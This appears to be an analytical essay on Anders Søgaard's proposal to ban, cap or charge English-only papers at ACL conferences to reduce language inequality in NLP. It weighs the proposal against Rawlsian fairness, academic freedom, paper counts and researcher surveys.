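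Barkhordar and colleagues found a share of 78% for 2023 to 2025, so the share does not seem to have fallen since. It has not necessarily risen either, because they counted a paper as English if its abstract named a well-known English benchmark but no language, and earlier counts may have treated such papers differently.

Søgaard thinks prestige is an important cause of the focus on English. The ACL's wiki, for example, ranked programs that label parts of speech by their accuracy on one collection of English text, so anyone who wanted to top the ranking had to work on English. He also objects to companies favouring young, urban, tech-savvy people, who adopt products early and send useful feedback. His proposals therefore cover unrepresentative groups of users and annotators as well as English.

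### Five justifications and his replies

Søgaard takes five common defences of unequal pay from a study by Julian Bank and applies them to NLP.

| Justification | Example in NLP | Søgaard's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | English data are plentiful, so work on English is quick. | This excuse never runs out, because opportunities keep producing more opportunities. |
| Desert | Early users put time and effort into a product. | They tend to be young, urban and well educated, so rewarding them creates a vicious circle. |
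| Procedure | Companies and laboratories may choose their own topics. | Ethics rules already limit researchers' freedom. |
| Need | Some groups need special tools. | He accepts this justification. |
| Reference | Other technologies also reach English-speaking markets first. | Precedent can excuse inequality indefinitely. |

He adds that the opportunity argument is often based on a false premise, because other languages have more data than researchers admit. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned from 40 gigabytes of text. Søgaard says that much is readily available for at least the 100 biggest languages, and cites an estimate of more than two million web pages for each. But a language with exactly two million pages would need an average of 20 kilobytes of usable text per page to reach 40 gigabytes. That is more than 3,000 English words, which is long for a web page.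 He is probably right about Bengali and Indonesian, but it is less clear that he is right about the smallest of the 100. His argument also doesn't cover the thousands of languages outside that group.

His reply on procedure is weaker, because a researcher can accept that the ACL may reject a paper over a specific harm and still deny that a conference should decide which languages people study.

He only partly accepts need as a reason for special treatment. His own example is tech-savvy users, who supposedly need more advanced tools. But he defends the needs of people with dyslexia, who may want simpler text, and of speakers of polysynthetic languages, which can express a whole English sentence in one long word. In effect, he accepts special treatment when it helps people whom ordinary software serves badly.

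Søgaard has heard all five arguments from colleagues, but he has no data on how common they are.

### Rawls and the promise of later benefit

Many NLP researchers define fairness as John Rawls did, by the position of the worst-off group. Suppose one system answers 70% of questions correctly in both English and Hausa, and another answers 95% correctly in English and 75% in Hausa. The second system is fairer by Rawls's standard, because Hausa speakers do better with it, but less fair by a standard of strict equality.

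Søgaard objects that this standard lets developers excuse a present gap by promising a later benefit, an argument he and a co-author have developed elsewhere. A company can release a product that works only in English and say that Hausa speakers will gain in the long run, and nobody can check the claim at the time. In his slides *NLP and Equality*, Søgaard asks what happens if nobody ever extends the technology to other groups, or if being first brings a huge market advantage. As an alternative, he presents the philosopher Kai Nielsen's principle that once a society has provided for its common values, its productive capacity and people's differing needs, everyone has a right to an equal share of what remains.

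This objection is a good one against empty promises but weak against Rawls, whose principle permits an inequality only if it really improves the position of the worst-off. A promise that nobody keeps fails that test. A funder or reviewer could guard against empty promises by asking for evidence, such as a date by which the developer will report results in Hausa. Rawls also wrote the principle for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to the error rate of one product is a stretch.

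Søgaard and his co-author also give practical reasons to care about the size of a gap. Badly served users may leave and take their data with them. A large gap can be a sign that a model relies on accidental patterns in the favoured group's data and will be unreliable when its users change. Early praise from well-served users can leave everyone else disappointed. These worries are sensible, but they mostly concern how well the product will serve people later, so a follower of Rawls who thinks ahead would share them.

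Strict equality also has a problem, because a developer can achieve it by making the English version worse. If a ban slowed progress in English and did nothing for Hausa, the gap would shrink without helping anyone. The promise of later benefit has partly come true since Søgaard wrote. Models have become much better in Hausa, although it is unclear how much research on English contributed.

### Quotas, charges and a one-year ban

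Søgaard considers milder remedies insufficient. He argues that collecting more data does not address the problem, because data often exist already, and that training methods that favour the worst-served group still allow considerable gaps. He therefore borrows three instruments from climate policy.

Under a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions, distributes permits and lets companies trade them. The ACL could likewise cap the number of English papers each year and auction the permits or share them out. A group in Kenya that works on Swahili could then sell its permit to a company that works on English, and the sale would fund research on a neglected language. But authors do not know whether a conference will accept their paper. If they needed a permit to submit, most permits would be wasted on rejected papers. If they needed one only to publish, the ACL would have to reject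 good papers whose authors could not afford a permit.

The second instrument is a penalty for research on English, modelled on a carbon tax. Researchers might pay higher conference fees, lose points from their review scores, or become ineligible for awards. An extra $200 would not matter to a large company but could prevent a student from attending. Deducting points would make review scores useless as a measure of quality, because a low score could indicate either a weak paper or a good one on English. Excluding papers on English from awards is the mildest option and fits Søgaard's diagnosis best, since awards influence what the field admires.

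He does not say how the ACL should spend the fees. Spending them on data in neglected languages would probably do more good than their deterrent effect. There is a precedent in political philosophy. In *Equality Amongst Speakers of English*, Shorten and Morales-Gálvez (2026) explain that learning English takes an estimated 10,000 hours, and that the main remedy philosophers propose is for native speakers to compensate those who have to learn it. By that reasoning, a fee is a payment for an advantage, and the ACL could charge it without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

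Søgaard compares the one-year ban to car-free Sundays, when a city closes its roads to cars. Conferences would reject papers on English without review, and could do the same to papers with biased groups of users or annotators. He suggests the ban may be the least intrusive and bureaucratic of the three options, and notes that car-free Sundays also promote a cause. But he leaves the choice to the research community.

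The climate comparison is flawed in two ways. Papers on English differ a great deal in their effects, and some of them expose inequality, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Authors can also resubmit a rejected English paper the following year, while cancelling a car journey prevents its emissions permanently. The ban would have a lasting effect only if some authors kept working on other languages after it ended.

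### What would have happened to 702 papers

ACL 2022 accepted 702 papers, and Søgaard says that 702 papers on other languages, or with better annotator pools, would be "a big step". But he estimates that only about 468 of the accepted papers were exclusively on English, so a ban would not have changed the other 234. With the newer figure of 78%, about 548 would have been exclusively on English, and a ban would not have changed the other 154.

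The benefit depends on what the researchers who wrote those 468 papers do. The shares in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Response to the ban | Share | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translate an English dataset | 50% | 234 | Tests in other languages, with English content and translation errors |
| Use original data in another language | 25% | 117 | New research on another language |
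| Publish elsewhere | 25% | 117 | The same English research at another venue |

Even 117 papers with original data would be a large gain. In the data from Barkhordar and colleagues, only 4% of papers studied a single language other than English. At a conference of this size, that would be about 28 papers, and the ban would raise the number to 145.

However, most of the gain might go to languages that are already well served. If the new papers followed the current pattern, in which Chinese accounts for about half of non-English papers, about 58 would be on Chinese and 59 on all other languages combined. Authors in a hurry would also prefer German or Japanese, which have ready-made datasets, to Hausa, and the ban would give them no reason to choose a neglected language.

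Søgaard expects some authors to machine-translate their data, but he thinks most would feel pressure to do better, because researchers know the flaws of translated datasets and because original ones often exist. Even a translated test can show that a method depends on English word order, though it will also keep the English content, as the Yoruba version of MMLU did.

He also welcomes the idea that a few students might publish in other fields. More authors would probably go to NeurIPS or ICLR, which already publish research on language models. The ACL could fill the empty places with papers it would otherwise have rejected. Some would be good papers that had received unfair reviews, and others would be weaker.

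The wording of the ban would matter too. If it applied only to English-only papers, researchers could avoid it by adding a small test in German. If it applied to any use of English data, it would also block research on translation between English and Hausa, which many Hausa speakers would find useful.

The field has also grown since 2022. If 78% of the roughly 17,000 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review in May 2026 were only on English, the organisers would have had to reject more than 13,000 under the ban. They would first have had to work out which language each paper was about, since many authors do not say.

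### Harm or failure to help

The case for a ban depends heavily on whether researchers who work on English harm other people or merely fail to help them. Most people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. A doctor who treats patients in Copenhagen does not wrong patients in Kano, Nigeria, even if they need her more.

Misuse is clearly a harm. According to *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), Hovy and Spruit define dual-use problems broadly, as unintended consequences of research that negatively affect people's lives. Unequal benefit fits this definition only if it leaves someone worse off, and an improvement in an English chatbot does not by itself make a Hausa speaker worse off than before.

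Sometimes, though, other people do lose. If a clinic replaces a Hausa-speaking receptionist with a chatbot that works badly in Hausa, patients lose a service they had. If better software lets an English-speaking freelancer work faster, a Hausa-speaking competitor may lose customers. A detector that wrongly flags posts in AAE harms the people who wrote them. These harms are real, but the clinic or website that chose to use the software usually bears more responsibility than the researcher who wrote an early paper on the method.

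Søgaard could reply that the harm is collective. Hundreds of papers on English a year influence which languages computers handle well, even though no single paper determines this. They also use up grants, reviewers' time and places on conference programmes, all of which are limited. This is the strongest reason to think that research on English does harm rather than merely failing to help. But it justifies a restriction only if the resources the restriction frees go to people who are now badly served, and the ban does not ensure that.

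If unequal benefit is a harm, the ACL may restrict research that causes it, in proportion to the harm. This principle would support requiring the developers of a hate-speech detector to report its errors on AAE, and perhaps rejecting the paper if the errors are serious and the authors ignore them. It would not support rejecting a harmless study of English grammar.

If unequal benefit is a failure to help, the ACL may persuade or pay people to help more and reward those who do, but it should not punish those who help someone else. An organisation may also owe its members things that they do not owe each other. The ACL collects fees from people in many countries, so it has good reason to divide its money and programme space fairly. For instance, it could reserve 50 places for strong papers on neglected languages. If the programme's size were fixed, this would displace some English papers, but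 only those that would otherwise have barely been accepted.

### Academic freedom and who should decide

In *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) argue that any ethical assessment should begin with a presumption in favour of the research. Opponents would have to show a real and significant probability of harm to overturn it, rather than researchers having to prove that their work is safe.

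They give two grounds for academic freedom. The practical one is that people who investigate freely are more likely to find the truth. The other is respect for researchers as persons, which makes it harder to justify stopping them because of what their work might lead to.

Banning research on English reverses the burden of proof, because it rejects every paper on English, even if nobody has shown that the paper does harm. Søgaard can fairly answer that the gaps between languages are well documented, but he also needs evidence that rejecting papers would narrow them, and his paper offers none.

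Another answer is that nobody has a right to publish at the ACL, and authors could still put their work online. That is persuasive if only one conference adopts the ban, but less so if all the main conferences do, as Søgaard also suggests, because young researchers need publications there to find jobs. Also, once conferences accept that they may exclude a topic for social reasons, people with opposite aims can use the same power, as with conditions on US research funding.

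Tsarapatsanis and Aletras were responding to *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020), which asked who should decide what NLP researchers may publish. Its test case was an EMNLP 2019 paper on software that predicts prison sentences from Chinese court records. The researchers had removed defendants' first names but left surnames and other details, and they mentioned no ethical review. At the time, the conference's call for papers gave reviewers no ethical grounds for rejecting the paper.

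Leins and colleagues found serious faults in the paper, but doubted that the ACL should be the field's ethical gatekeeper or had the resources for it. They favoured requiring a data statement with every new dataset, and suggested a structured risk assessment for new models and code. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras thought the objections to the paper itself were too speculative, because nobody had shown that Chinese courts planned to use such software.

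Leins and colleagues also describe a case from biology. The virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make bird flu spread between ferrets, and the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before publishing. The government was reacting to a specific danger in one paper. A ban on English would be easy to run because nobody would have to judge the danger of each paper. But someone would have to decide for the whole field that a paper's language matters more than anything else about it, and the doubts about the ACL as gatekeeper apply even more strongly to that decision.

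### Who would bear the cost

Søgaard writes that changing course would take "limited effort". He expects most PhD students to adapt faster than industry laboratories, and some to benefit. This is plausible for a student who is just starting, but not for one who has six months left and a thesis based on English data. Søgaard proposes allowing each institution a limited number of English papers if many students would otherwise lose out. Announcing the ban two years ahead would also help, but his paper appeared in December 2022 and discussed a ban at ACL 2023 or 2024.

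Poorer universities could gain or lose from the ban. A group with no money for annotators can publish research on English because free datasets exist, and the ban would take that option away. But a group in northern Nigeria can find Hausa speakers more easily than a group in California, and it would have less competition for a year.

The ban would most clearly wrong disadvantaged speakers of English. In 2019, it would have kept Sap and colleagues' study of hate-speech detectors out of that year's ACL conference. It would exclude papers on African American English, which has more than 30 million speakers, while allowing papers on Danish, which has about six million speakers in one of the world's richest countries.

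Shorten and Morales-Gálvez make a similar comparison between a speaker of AAE and a northern European who has learned a prestigious variety of English. Either can be at a disadvantage, depending on the setting. The European had to learn English as a second language, while the AAE speaker may face prejudice against the variety they grew up speaking. They list nine kinds of inequality among speakers of English, including access to opportunities, the effort of learning, and whether listeners take a speaker's views seriously. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez also acknowledge that some of the most serious inequalities are between people who speak English and people who do not.

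An exemption for papers that compare groups of English speakers would solve most of this problem. Some authors would add a test on AAE just to qualify, but the results would still be useful.

The ban would do little harm to companies, because they can sell English models without publishing at the ACL. It might also delay methods that would later help speakers of other languages. That harm would probably be small, because authors would postpone most English papers or publish them elsewhere, which would also keep the benefits of the ban small.

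### English as a distraction from deeper causes

In *Global English*, the linguist Hultgren (2020) calls the worldwide spread of English a "red herring". She shares the concern about injustice but thinks blaming the language draws attention away from economic and political causes. She cites a study in which 20 countries produced 80.4% of the world's scientific output and held 78.4% of its wealth. Germany, Spain and Switzerland were among the ten most productive, although English is not their main language.

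Hultgren's best example is Denmark, where all eight universities had policies that encouraged people to use Danish and English side by side. But the government gave universities more money when their researchers published in high-ranking journals, most of which are in English. The funding rule pushed researchers towards English, and she argues that no language policy alone will reverse this.

A one-year ban has a similar weakness, because citations, jobs and popular benchmarks would still reward work on English after it ended. But the Danish case also suggests that researchers respond to rules about money and status, so it counts in favour of Søgaard's charges, especially a permanent rule about awards.

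Hultgren's argument also applies less well to software than to scientific publishing. A German physicist can learn English and publish in it, but a Hausa speaker who needs medical advice from a chatbot today doesn't have time to learn it first. The chatbot also gives rich and poor Hausa speakers the same wrong answer.

In *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) trace bias in language technology to centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia, and argue that technical fixes will fail unless people address those causes. They nevertheless propose requiring a government team with auditors and social scientists to approve new NLP systems before their public release.

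Unlike a conference ban, this would reach companies and apply when software begins to affect people. Much would depend on the standard for approval. No current model would pass if the team demanded equal performance in every language. If the team withheld a chatbot from Nigeria because it worked poorly in Hausa, Nigerians who use it in English would lose access too. A more workable rule would require companies to publish performance results for each language they advertise, and to meet a minimum standard before offering risky services, such as medical advice, in that language.

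### What researchers think and what conferences have done

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed NLP researchers a few months before Søgaard's paper appeared. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the views of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two ACL papers in the previous three years, about 5% of all such researchers. The survey's percentages exclude respondents who took no position.

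| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence on the field. | 74% |
| Ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress. | 74% |
| Anonymous review justifies limits on sharing papers under review. | 63% |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse. | 59% |
| Governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems. | 41% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems. | 25% |

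The survey had no question about English or inequality between languages, so it cannot show how many researchers would support a ban. Søgaard writes that there is "widespread agreement" on the need to regulate NLP, but only 41% of respondents wanted governments to do so. Many might still accept a rule from their own conferences. Most supported anonymity rules that restricted when they could share their work, presumably because they thought the rules made reviewing fairer.

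The sample was also geographically unbalanced. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while those in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. This matters because researchers who work in Hindi or Japanese every day may feel differently about English.

The later survey in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* went to members of the ACL's group on text-generating systems. It grew out of four questions about negative effects, good practice, topics that should be off limits and existing regulations. None of the four mentions inequality between languages.

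No major NLP conference appears to have adopted a ban, a tradable quota or a charge on English papers. The ACL's conferences continued to accept English-only papers in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The closest measures are milder and predate Søgaard's proposal. He notes that the ACL had already tried to encourage work on more languages through special conference themes and best-paper awards.
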